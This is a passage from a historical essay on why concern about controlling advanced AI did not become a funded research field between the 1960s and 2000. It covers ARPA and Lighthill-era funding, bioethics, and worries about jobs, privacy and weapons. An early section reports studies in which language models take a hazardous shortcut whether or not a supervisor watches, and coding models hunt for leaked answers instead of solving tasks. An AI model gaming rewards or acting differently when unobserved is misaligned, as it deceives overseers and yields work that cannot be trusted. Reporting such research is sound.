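Seven years passed before *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) appeared. No laboratory, series of meetings or funding programme seems to have resulted from either paper.

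This counts against the idea that the only obstacle was the lack of a workable problem. Weld and Etzioni had a precise problem, a partial solution, a list of next steps and a good reputation, and they did not ask anyone to believe in a machine takeover. In Fujimura's terms, they could do the work in their own laboratory, but hardly anyone outside it wanted the results. A less generous reading is that their problem was easy to solve in a world where nothing unexpected happens and perhaps too hard without that assumption, which would have left a new student with little to do.

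### Would the results have lasted?

Weld and Etzioni's algorithm is of little use to someone training a language model, because present AI systems are not built on the kind of planner they used. The problem they addressed has stayed relevant longer, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included harmful side effects among its five topics in 2016. Work from the 1970s would probably have fared similarly, because a solution usually depends on how the machine works, while a good description of a problem can remain useful after the machines change.

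A smaller change in technology shows the same thing. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of small grid puzzles that researchers had designed in 2017 for an earlier kind of learning program. Some of the puzzles have an observed reward, which the system tries to collect, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wanted. One puzzle has a hazardous shortcut that a supervisor sometimes watches. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged about 28 points on the observed reward but only 13 on the hidden one. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward, the gap between the two rewards widened.

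The models had not been told the goal, so some of the failures may be misunderstandings. To check this, one model was told that the goal of another puzzle was to complete laps of a track. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but a different model scored 48 without the hint. Misunderstanding can also make a model look good. One model got a high score for not resisting shutdown because it thought the shutdown tile was an item to collect.

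Models that do ordinary programming show the same kind of behaviour. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models repair jobs from large software projects, after removing every copy of the real repair from their reach. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest jobs. Gui thinks they learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers had leaked.

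The student's calculation would have predicted that systems take rewards they have not earned, but it would have predicted the details poorly. A machine that knew the penalties and weighed its chances would have avoided the shortcut while the supervisor was watching. And if Gui is right, the coding models are repeating behavior that was rewarded in training more than they are calculating. An experiment with a trial-and-error learner such as MENACE might have taught the student more about this than the equation.

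Theory without experiments has a weaker record. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, and in 2017 it shifted its main effort to a new programme with more engineering. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes MIRI's leadership as saying in 2020 that this second effort had "largely failed", and adds that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI began to scale back its research on the problem in late 2020 (MIRI 2024). An employee who commented on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* took a more favourable view of the theory team, calling it "a slam dunk at the time" and saying its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. Both judgements could be right, because an idea can change how people discuss a problem without helping anyone build a safer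 system.

MIRI attempted something much harder than a doctoral thesis. But it had paid staff and could draw on forty more years of mathematics than a theory institute founded in 1972, so its difficulties suggest that such an institute would not have solved the problem either.

### Would an early field have helped?

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered when people should work on a distant danger. He thought early technical work loses much of its value through "nearsightedness", because nobody can tell from far away which problem will matter or what tools will be available. He wrote that it was quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But some kinds of work are worth more if done early, such as recruiting people who will recruit others, or changing direction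 before going far the wrong way. He thought doing such work early could make it worth ten times as much, though both figures were guesses.

Ord was looking 25 to 35 years ahead, but the median respondent to Michie's 1972 poll expected human-level machines in about fifty years, so it was harder then to foresee which research would be useful. On this view, the best thing to do in 1972 was to train a few people and keep the question under discussion.

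A sceptic can reply that a field needs results to attract researchers, and that early results would mostly have been about symbolic programs. Students would have spent decades learning techniques that the rest of AI largely abandoned after 2012. The field would probably have lost funding in the two AI winters, as other AI research did. Its researchers might even have done harm. If they had spent the 1980s warning that expert systems were about to escape control, other AI researchers would have had another failed forecast to cite when the subject came up again.

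Those who think an early field would have helped can reply that its first results did not need to be right. Ord himself acknowledged that some technical research may have to come early, to earn academic respect and give recruits something concrete. He also credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with the argument that if the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each person's work counts for more. McCarthy thought intelligent machines could be anywhere from five to five hundred years away, so he had good reason to want some research done early in case they arrived soon.

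An early field probably could not have steered AI towards machines that people understand, as McCarthy wanted. Neural networks took over because they worked better than the alternatives, and a few dozen safety researchers could hardly have prevented that.

There seems to have been enough to do in the 1970s for a handful of theses and perhaps one small group, though not for a discipline with hundreds of members. The shortage of workable problems can therefore explain why a field would have grown slowly, but not why nobody was paid to work in one. An early field would mainly have produced trained researchers. A student who finished a thesis on the reward button in 1975, at 27, would have been 64 in 2012. By then that student could have trained two generations of researchers who already knew why a machine might behave well only until its overseers stopped watching.

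## Who paid for AI research, and did money decide the outcome?

In 1972, a doctoral student who wanted to study the reward button would have needed a stipend and many hours on a large computer. In the United States, the Defense Department would probably have paid for both. In Britain, the money would have come from the Science Research Council (SRC), which McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* called the main funding body for university science. Neither agency had any particular reason to want such a thesis.

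### What the sponsors wanted

AI research began with private money. In 1955 McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund the Dartmouth workshop. Two of its officers, Warren Weaver and Robert Morison, had doubts about the idea, but the foundation gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries, and companies paid their own employees. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives much of the credit to Claude Shannon, whose reputation got McCarthy a hearing. IBM also helped at first and took McCarthy into its laboratories, but in about 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI.

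The military was already funding AI research by then. The Air Force and the Navy paid for most of Newell and Simon's early work. At MIT, a military-funded laboratory verbally agreed to give McCarthy and Minsky "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" in return for supervising some graduate students. ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 and greatly increased the funding. Project MAC, its programme at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

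ARPA wanted better systems for military command and control, and J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, argued that AI was the key to them. He interpreted that goal so broadly that researchers hardly noticed the military purpose. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, later wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

None of these sponsors had a duty to ask where the research might lead in fifty years. ARPA was responsible for military technology, the SRC for choosing good science from the applications it received, and IBM for selling computers. The National Science Foundation was the obvious civilian agency to take on that duty in the United States, but it had no directorate for computing in the 1950s and 1960s. Federal money for computing came from a collection of agencies that the National Research Council describes as legacies of the periods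 in which they were created. Because no agency oversaw computing as a whole, none was responsible for its dangers.

But no agency forbade the subject either. In the 1960s ARPA supported its favoured groups without competitive review or demands for specific results. McCarthy or Minsky could have put a student to work on Wiener's problem without asking permission, but neither seems to have done so. This weakens any explanation that relies mainly on money, because the best-funded researchers also had the most freedom.

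### The Mansfield Amendment

That freedom shrank after 1969. During the Vietnam War, many people thought the military had too much influence over universities, and Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to projects of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Congress placed a similar restriction on ARPA itself in 1973. The laws were meant to reduce the military's influence on academic science, but AI laboratories that kept their ARPA funding had to make their work more military.

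In the same year as the amendment, Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own budget line, which made AI spending easier for officials to question. Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, according to the National Research Council, but ARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results.

A speech recognition project shows how insecure ARPA funding could be. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971, and his advisers set the goal of recognizing a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and some ARPA managers thought the project had failed. The agency cancelled the planned second five years.

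A project on controlling machines that did not exist would have been even harder to defend. An applicant could have said that commanders need to be able to stop their own machines, as Wiener had argued about missiles, but there is no sign that any applicant did.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the pressure came from the Science Research Council (SRC), which was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh also wanted it to buy the expensive American computer that most US researchers used. In September 1971 the SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, with no background in AI. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) reports a bill found among Lighthill's papers. He charged £491.40 for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day, about an eighth of what Michie later requested for his study of social implications.

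The report was less independent than it looked. Agar shows that the SRC steered Lighthill at the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer". Haigh goes further, writing that the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's career-long conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems. Both explanations could be true, since a council that wants a particular answer can choose a reviewer likely to give it sincerely.

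The SRC published the report with replies from other scientists as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill divided AI into three parts:

- **A, advanced automation**, built machines to do specific jobs, such as recognising printed characters.
- **B, building robots**, imitated human abilities such as coordinating hand and eye, and was supposed to connect the other two.
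- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system**, used programs to test theories about the brain and mind.

He thought A and C had made respectable if disappointing progress, but he doubted that B was worth doing, and without B there was little reason to treat AI as one subject. He identified the "combinatorial explosion" as the main technical obstacle. If a program has ten options at each step, there are a million possible sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve, so a faster computer hardly helps. Michie must have found the scheme familiar, because he had divided the subject in a very similar way for the SRC in the 1960s, including the bridge.

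The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who defended the field, argued that B was the heart of AI and deserved support. But he also wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that there were too few first-class people to spend £1 million on immediately.

British AI lost the confidence of its funders for almost a decade. Martin Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a research funding board, offered an explanation in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990). He compared such boards to the jury he served on in the same period. In both, he wrote, most members had no view of their own and were grateful to anyone who expressed a strong one. He therefore thought the Lighthill report had most effect on the great majority who had not read it and knew only that it was against AI.

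The University of Edinburgh reorganised its AI groups, and Michie was sidelined. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that this had helped AI there to flourish, though he was not a neutral observer. Lighthill's report certainly weakened Michie, but it is less clear that it stopped his plans for more meetings, since most of the people he needed worked abroad.

The effect of Lighthill's report in the United States is disputed. The Defense Department set up its own panel, and DARPA (formerly ARPA) moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. But Saul Amarel, a leading AI researcher, said of the report that "it didn't affect this country".

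Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members when the report came out, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. He suspects that the funding squeeze mostly hurt the few famous laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs. Most of the society's new members had no large DARPA contract to protect and were free to take up Wiener's question, but they did not take it up either.

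### Boom and contraction in the 1980s

AI funding recovered quickly after 1980. Japan announced its Fifth Generation programme to build intelligent computers, Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, and in 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. US federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share for applied research rose from 58 to 69 per cent. DARPA wanted an automated co-pilot for the Air Force, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy.

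The federal total for those five years was about $1.05 billion. A thousandth of it would have paid two or three researchers to study loss of control for the whole period.

The contraction started in industry. Companies had been selling expensive computers designed to run LISP, the main AI programming language, but cheaper general-purpose workstations soon wiped out demand for them. Customers began to doubt expert systems, and contractors struggled to meet the milestones of Strategic Computing, which the defence policy site War on the Rocks describes as fading into "embarrassed obscurity" in the early 1990s. Lam, replying to his critics in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, quoted a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* headline about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991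 to $22 million in 1996.

### Did insecure funding keep people quiet?

Suppose a laboratory gets most of its money from one sponsor, which reviews the work every year or two, and its director comes to believe that intelligent machines could be dangerous. Everybody would share any benefit of a public warning, which might not arrive for decades, but the laboratory itself could lose funding, perhaps next year, if the sponsor gets nervous or Congress asks questions. The warning would also revive forecasts that have already embarrassed the field. It is easier for the director to say nothing, even if nobody is lying or conspiring.

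AI was unusually exposed to this pressure because, as Haigh points out, it had few sponsors, needed costly machines and sold almost nothing. Its health depended on persuading rich sponsors that "spectacular success was just around the corner".

The best direct evidence comes from Lighthill's text. In 1972 "able and respected scientists" wrote to him about the future of AI and raised the possibility, among others, of machine intelligence "exceeding human intelligence by the year 2000". Such predictions led Lighthill to compare the field's earlier predictions with its results, which were poor. Forecasting superhuman machines to a funder's reviewer therefore did the field some harm. Lighthill does not say who wrote the letters. He lists I. J. Good, along with McCarthy, Minsky and Michie, among the people whose work or comments had helped him.

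But this is evidence about researchers' boasts rather than their warnings. The researchers who wrote to Lighthill spoke freely about superhuman machines, even though he was advising on the field's funding. They called the possibilities "awe-inspiring", and nothing Lighthill reports from the letters mentions danger. One would expect this if researchers were advertising the hopes and hiding the hazards, but also if they weren't worried.

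Two people in the same dispute did things the theory does not predict. Michie published his *Nature* article, with its poll on a machine takeover, on 23 February 1973, around the time the SRC published Lighthill's report. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh, replying to Lighthill, warned that automation developed without regard to the science of the mind was likely to "inflict multiple injuries on human society". A hazard can be a good argument for funding if the applicant offers to deal with it, and this one helped Longuet-Higgins's case for support because he worked on the science of the mind.

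The timing does not fit the theory very well either. If insecure funding kept researchers quiet, they should have spoken up in the 1960s, when ARPA was generous and undemanding, and again in the mid-1980s. Minsky and Moravec did publish remarks about dangerous machines in 1984 and 1988, which slightly supports the theory, but neither boom produced a research programme.

So the evidence fits the theory but doesn't show that it is true. Fear of losing grants probably made some people more careful about what they said, especially in the 1970s. To show that this fear mattered much, a historian would need at least one case of somebody who wanted to warn about the danger but held back because of a sponsor, and nobody seems to have published one.

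### What bioethics had besides money

Bioethics is the closest comparison in time, and it shared a funder with AI. By the end of 1972 the Rockefeller Foundation had supported the Dartmouth workshop, the Hastings Center and Michie's meeting, so a lack of sympathy at the foundation is unlikely to fully explain why early warnings about AI did not produce a research field.

Muehlhauser estimates that bioethics received $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. John D. Rockefeller III and Elizabeth Dollard gave personally to the Hastings Center, and the National Endowment for the Humanities contributed federal funds. The Kennedy Foundation paid for programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin as well as its own institute. His estimate averages $1 million to $2 million a year, while AI at Project MAC alone had cost about $770,000 a year.

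The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey think that bioethics would probably have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without it, but he finds it hard to be sure. Other factors also contributed a good deal to the field's growth.

Doctors were already facing the problems that bioethics took up. Surgeons had begun to transplant hearts, and hospitals with too few dialysis machines had to decide which patients would live. There were also scandals. In the worst, the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The press exposed the study in July 1972, three years after the Hastings Center opened, so it cannot explain why the field began, but it helps explain why politicians soon wanted the field's advice.

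Bioethics also had people who were free to take up the subject. Many of the first bioethicists were theologians or philosophers, whose careers did not depend on the goodwill of surgeons. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that American doctors had left medical ethics to others. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let physicians interpret its ethical principles individually, so no medical body could speak with authority on hard cases. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. The comparison is useful because the medicine was much the same in both places, though American foundations may also have been more willing to fund bioethics.

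Finally, there was more demand for bioethics than a foundation could have created with $20 million. Courts and government commissions had to decide cases and write rules, and by the 1970s there were specialists to consult. The Belmont Report of 1978, written mainly by Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute, set out principles for research on human subjects. In 1983 a survey of more than 400 larger hospitals found that only 4.3 per cent had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and within two years the figure was 60 per cent.

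AI researchers neglected the question of control at least as thoroughly as American doctors had neglected ethics, so an outsider could have taken it over with little resistance. But there were no customers for this work. No judge had to rule on whether a machine had escaped its owner's control, and no hospital had a machine that might do so. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who took most interest in AI, was arguing that AI would not work.

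Money might still have made a difference. A million dollars a year in the 1970s would have been ample for one small group working on problems like the reward button, and the group might have lasted as long as its patron did. But there would have been no demand for its results, and demand is what turned the work of a few bioethics centres into required courses and hospital committees.

### Did anyone refuse to pay?

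The known record suggests that research on the dangers of advanced AI lacked money more because nobody asked for much than because funders turned people down. As far as anyone knows, Wiener and Good never asked a funder for money. Michie's requests were small: a week at a villa, £4,000, and later help with meetings in Greece. Nobody is known to have asked for a centre, a professorship or a five-year programme before 2000, when private donors began to pay for one.

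This conclusion rests on very few files. Powell used Michie's papers and the Rockefeller Foundation's, and Agar used Lighthill's at University College London. Nobody seems to have searched the records of ARPA, the National Science Foundation or the other large foundations for proposals on this subject. Several kinds of document would help to settle the matter:

- **Rejected proposals.** A few serious applications to study loss of control, with the reviewers' reasons for refusing them, would show that funders were unwilling. If the registers of applications turned out to contain none, that would support the other explanation.
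- **The letters to Lighthill.** The originals would show whether the scientists who predicted superhuman machines also mentioned danger, and whether Lighthill left that part out.
- **Drafts and private advice.** A passage on hazards that somebody cut from a grant application, or a letter telling a colleague to keep quiet until the contract was renewed, would be direct evidence that insecure funding silenced people.

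An empty register of rejected proposals would not settle whether money decided the outcome, because people who expect a refusal often don't apply. If Michie had taken Lord Balfour's advice and dropped the £4,000 study, no funder would have had a proposal to reject.

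## Where did worries about computers go instead?

Other worries about computers did get money and attention: worries about jobs, privacy, weapons and the conduct of people who worked with computers. Between 1964 and 1985, they led to a presidential commission, a federal law, a campaigning association and a new university subject. Most were about machines that already existed.

### Jobs

On 6 July 1964 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on a bill to create a commission on automation. The hearing record, *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, 1964), includes statements from the president of the machinists' union, the chairman of United Aircraft and two academics. Congress passed the bill within a month, and President Johnson signed it on 19 August.

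The commission had fourteen members, including Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, A. J. Hayes, president of the machinists' union, and the economist Robert Solow. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM joined after another member died, but because IBM sold computers, he dissociated himself from any recommendation about them. The members met for two days a month from January 1965 and reported in February 1966.

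*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, guarantee families a minimum income and set up a computerised system for matching people to jobs. In an introduction, the chairman, Howard Bowen, mentioned the fear that machines would eventually eliminate all but a few jobs, and added that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down" technological progress. Congress had asked which workers, industries and regions were likely to suffer over the next ten years, so a machine that might arrive in fifty years was outside the commission's remit.

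A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the commission had been "appointed to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". By the time it reported, the improving economy had eased much of that fear. Unemployment had fallen from about 5 per cent when Johnson signed the bill to 3.8 per cent when the report came out, according to Conversable Economist (2014). Bowen credited tax cuts and other fiscal policies. Falling unemployment is a simpler explanation for why the automation scare faded than disappointment with AI, though both may have contributed.

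The totals did not reassure everyone. Commentary's *Automation and the State* argued that output had grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. People on both sides of that argument could consult employment figures, but nobody published comparable figures on how close people were to losing control of their machines.

### Privacy

In the mid-1960s, officials and social scientists proposed a national data centre to combine the statistical records of many federal agencies. Members of Congress held hearings, and the plan was abandoned. But the agencies continued to computerise their separate files, and in 1972 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed a committee to study them. Willis Ware of RAND chaired it, and its members included Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist whose article Michie had put on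 the Lake Como reading list.

The committee's 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, set out a short code of practice. No organisation should keep a system of personal records secret. People should be able to find out what a record says about them, correct it, and prevent its use for a purpose they had not agreed to. Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act at the end of 1974, a few months after Watergate forced President Nixon to resign. The law covered only federal agencies, but it turned a general unease about computers into legal duties that citizens could enforce in court.

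### Weapons

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of discussions among researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in 1981. One of its aims was to challenge both superpowers' dependence on unreliable computer systems. The researchers had reason to worry, since American early-warning computers had falsely reported Soviet missile attacks in November 1979 and June 1980. About 400 computer scientists had joined CPSR by the mid-1980s, according to *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl, 1986).

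Of the organised worries, this one came closest to Wiener's. Trappl, an AI researcher in Vienna, made nearly the same point as Wiener about speed when he discussed the battle management programs the Pentagon was then planning. He wrote that removing every error from such complicated software was almost impossible, and that in battle there would be too little time to correct even an obviously wrong action.

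He also retold a warning by the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who used his 1980 Turing Award lecture to attack Ada, the Pentagon's new programming language. Hoare urged his audience not to allow the language, in its existing state, to be used for nuclear power stations, cruise missiles or early-warning systems. A software company advertised its "exceptionally fail-safe" military software, written in Ada, on the back cover of the journal that printed the lecture.

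CPSR's members and Hoare feared that a weapon would go wrong because its program contained mistakes. Wiener had also feared a weapon that worked perfectly but pursued the wrong goal. Still, a computer scientist who worried about fast machines and nuclear war in 1983 could join an association, while Wiener's readers in 1960 had none to join.

### Professional conduct

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966. By the early 1970s it also had a special interest group on computers and society, with its own newsletter.

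University teaching followed. While teaching medical ethics in the mid-1970s, the philosopher Walter Maner noticed that computers often changed the problems his students discussed or made them harder. He began a course on what he called computer ethics and put together a starter kit for others who wanted to teach it. By 1985 the subject had a textbook by Deborah Johnson and a much-cited essay by James Moor, who argued that computers let people do things for which no rules yet existed. Students discussed who owned a program, who was liable when it failed, and what a programmer should do when an employer asked for something improper.

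Computer ethics gained courses, a literature and new scholars much as bioethics had, although more slowly and with far less money. Its growth shows that philosophers could make a living from thinking about computers. Its students could have asked what follows if a machine is more capable than its owner, but few of the cases that engineers dealt with raised that question.

### The 1973 Delphi study

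AI researchers also surveyed the harm and good their work might do. Firschein and colleagues, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, presented the study at the main AI conference in 1973, and Michie chose it as reading for his proposed Edinburgh course. *Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, described the method more fully.

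They first listed 21 products that AI might lead to. They took the list to a workshop of engineers in San Francisco, who had to imagine advising the board of a company called International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc. The engineers considered whether each product was feasible, how the company might sell it, and how the product would affect society.

Alongside this, 41 AI experts took part in a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send back a summary of everyone's answers, and the experts may then revise their own. Here there were three rounds, with questions about both dates and effects. These are some of the results:

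| Product | Prototype expected | Effects raised |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by face, voice or fingerprint | Late 1970s | Government monitoring of individuals |
| Industrial robot with sight and touch | About 1980 | Safer production, displaced factory workers |
| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | Care in remote places, a changed role for doctors, population pressure from longer lives |
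| System that draws conclusions from streams of data | Early 1980s | Guidance for policy, monitoring of citizens |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | Mid-1980s | Displaced secretaries |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | Doubt about when a patient is dead, or has become a machine |

Many of the dates were much too early, but the effects were sensible guesses, and several have since come true. Firschein and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise had weaknesses. The three rounds together took an expert about five hours, and some who disliked the method answered half-heartedly. The organisers wanted to give more weight to people who knew more, but modest experts underrated themselves and novices overrated themselves, so nearly everybody was rated "moderately expert".

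Very little of the study was about losing control. The magazine's subheading was that automatic thinkers "may 'control' our future", but the article did not describe how. Its list of general effects included decisions concentrated in fewer hands and complete dependence on machines for such things as economic forecasting. The method made a longer discussion unlikely, because the survey started from products a company could sell within about fifteen years and considered what each would do. This approach could identify effects such as secretaries losing their jobs, but the danger Good described did not belong to any product on the list. The conference paper even included a table of when experts expected human-level machines. AI Impacts notes that the table appears to come from the 1972 poll, which had also asked about a takeover.

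The article did raise two questions about safety. One was whether a designer should be free to send autonomous machines into streets and homes without review, since some laboratory robots were already fast and strong enough to injure people. The other was who would decide whether a formula was antisocial, and how anyone could validate it, when a machine applied it in place of a person's judgement. The second question is close to Wiener's problem of giving a machine the purpose people actually want.

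Firschein and colleagues proposed a review board like those in medicine, with members from AI, law and politics, to recommend legislation and set standards. The proposal was more definite than Good's proposed association, and it appeared in a magazine that many engineers received. There is no sign that anyone set up the board.

The eight references in *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), a short commentary on the conference, give some idea of what else its readers were thinking about. They include works on health care politics, city information systems and the social effects of computers. The one closest to loss of control is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (credited in the list to H. G. Wells), a short story about people who depend entirely on a machine that fails.

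### Weizenbaum's question

Joseph Weizenbaum became a critic of computing because of how people responded to his own program. ELIZA, which he published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements back into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it, and some psychiatrists suggested that programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not they can.

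Joseph Weizenbaum worried about two kinds of computer application. He called the first "simply obscene", in a passage reproduced in Rosenberg's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988). His example was a proposal to connect an animal's brain and visual system to a computer, which he considered "an attack on life itself". (The Delphi study's list of products had included just such a "machine-animal symbiont".) He also put in this category the use of computers to replace people in work that calls for respect, understanding or love, such as a judge's or a therapist's. The second kind met no pressing need and had irreversible side effects that were hard to foresee. He included automatic speech recognition in this group, partly because it would make it cheap for governments to listen to telephone calls.

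Weizenbaum's book made many AI researchers furious. John McCarthy called it "moralistic and incoherent" in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book", and thought that such vehement but vague moralising invited abuse by the authorities. Weizenbaum had mocked his colleagues as the "artificial intelligentsia" and quoted McCarthy as asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answering "Nothing."

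Weizenbaum and Good both warned about AI, but their concerns were nearly independent. Good asked whether people could stay in control of a machine that surpassed them, so his worry depended on a forecast that such a machine would be built. Weizenbaum needed no forecast to argue that a computer should not be a judge. Even if it passed fair sentences and obeyed every instruction, he thought it would be unfit for the role because it had never lived a human life. Good's worry, in turn, could apply to a machine that was never used in courts or clinics and only designed other machines.

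The two questions also call for different responses. If Good was right, researchers needed to work out safeguards. Weizenbaum mostly wanted researchers to avoid certain work. He came nearest to Wiener in a chapter on programs so large and so often patched that nobody understands them, but even there he was mainly concerned that nobody would take responsibility for what the programs did. Weizenbaum was the best-known critic inside AI, so a worried graduate student who read him would find reasons to leave the field or choose projects more carefully, but hardly anything to investigate.

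### What AI researchers counted as impact in the 1980s

Michie failed in the 1970s to raise £4,000 for a study of AI's effects on society, but in 1983 the Austrian science ministry gave Trappl a grant for one. Trappl had become "more and more troubled" about where the research was leading, and he noticed that some colleagues wondered whether they were in the position of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. An international research institute near Vienna hosted a three-day meeting for AI researchers from both sides of the Iron Curtain. Each invitee was asked to describe the likely social and economic effects within ten years and, separately, to speculate about the long run.

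Trappl listed the eight impacts he considered most important, and loss of control was not among them. The eight were changes in work, new industries, a wider or narrower gap between rich and poor countries, more efficient but more vulnerable weapons, better surveillance, the spread of computational ideas through the sciences, machines with "individuality", and drastic changes in how people understand themselves.

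The researchers had considered the possibility of very capable machines. Roger Schank and Stephen Slade thought an AI program might win a Nobel prize in the next century. They also imagined one that managed a politician's campaign, and Trappl added that a program with so much political knowledge should probably stand for office itself. He asked how people's view of themselves would change "when confronted with a superior intelligence". He discussed this under the heading of culture, as a blow to human pride, whereas Good would have wanted to know what the superior intelligence was going to do.

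Jobs took up much more space, and the contributors disagreed about them. Makoto Nagao expected intelligent systems to create many more jobs than they destroyed, while Margaret Boden thought they would decimate factory and clerical work. In a 1984 essay reprinted in the volume, Nils Nilsson argued that AI would greatly reduce the need for human labour, and questioned whether this was bad. People feared losing both their income and their sense of purpose, but Nilsson thought inventing unnecessary jobs was the wrong way to replace lost income. He favoured schemes such as James Albus's national fund, which would invest borrowed money in automated industry and pay the profits to the public as dividends.

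Nilsson, like Good, expected machines to take over most of what people do for a living. But he asked who would own the machines and share the proceeds, and assumed that the machines would keep working for their owners. That was a reasonable assumption about the robots of 1984. Four years later, Rosenberg, another AI researcher, called for a major programme of study on work, privacy, decision-making and the organisation of society. He asked who would make decisions and for whose benefit, and worried about bureaucrats who hid behind a supposedly infallible computer.

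### Did the nearer worries crowd out the distant one?

Few computer scientists were willing to spend time on the social effects of their work. Firschein and colleagues complained that most experts had little time for such "extracurricular studies", and an expert who had just spent five hours on a questionnaire about talking typewriters may have felt they had done their share. Weizenbaum sat on the privacy committee and wrote the decade's main critique of AI. If people like him had not been busy with more immediate problems, perhaps a few would have worked on the one Good raised.

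But if other worries about computers had crowded out concern about controlling advanced AI, there should be evidence of it, and that evidence is hard to find. Nobody is known to have moved from studying jobs to studying control when the fear of automation subsided after 1966. Trappl's meeting had money, willing experts and an explicit invitation to speculate about the distant future, yet his list still did not include control. There is also no known case of colleagues or funders steering a researcher who wanted to study control toward privacy or weapons instead.

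More likely, the distant danger would have been neglected anyway. AI researchers had mostly stopped forecasting human-level machines in the early 1970s, and Muehlhauser (2016) found in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. People worried about the machines they expected to have, so they feared that clerks would lose their jobs, not that machines would outwit humans.

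Wiener gave warnings of both kinds. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. Reuther, whose union represented car workers, had good reason to be interested, and fifteen years later he was on the commission. Wiener was also famous when he warned about badly stated purposes in 1960, and that warning appeared in a leading journal, but no group of people stood to lose their livelihoods the next year if everyone ignored it.

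People don't seem to have needed actual victims to organise around a danger from computers. CPSR's members organised against an accidental nuclear war that had not happened, but they could point to real missiles and false alarms. No one could point to anything similar for an ultraintelligent machine.

The later history of the review board's two questions fits this explanation. In January 1979 a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker named Robert Williams. By 1986 the United States had a national safety standard for industrial robots, which covered things like barriers and emergency stops. No antisocial formula had killed anyone, and the question of who should check such a formula was still undecided.

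## How did warnings about recombinant DNA lead to rules and research within a few years?

Recombinant DNA had not killed anyone either when biologists began to worry about it in the early 1970s, but by the summer of 1976 they had paused some of their own experiments and the US government had issued rules for the rest. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA cut from one organism to DNA from another. A bacterium that takes in the combined DNA copies it whenever it divides, and may make the proteins the added genes code for.

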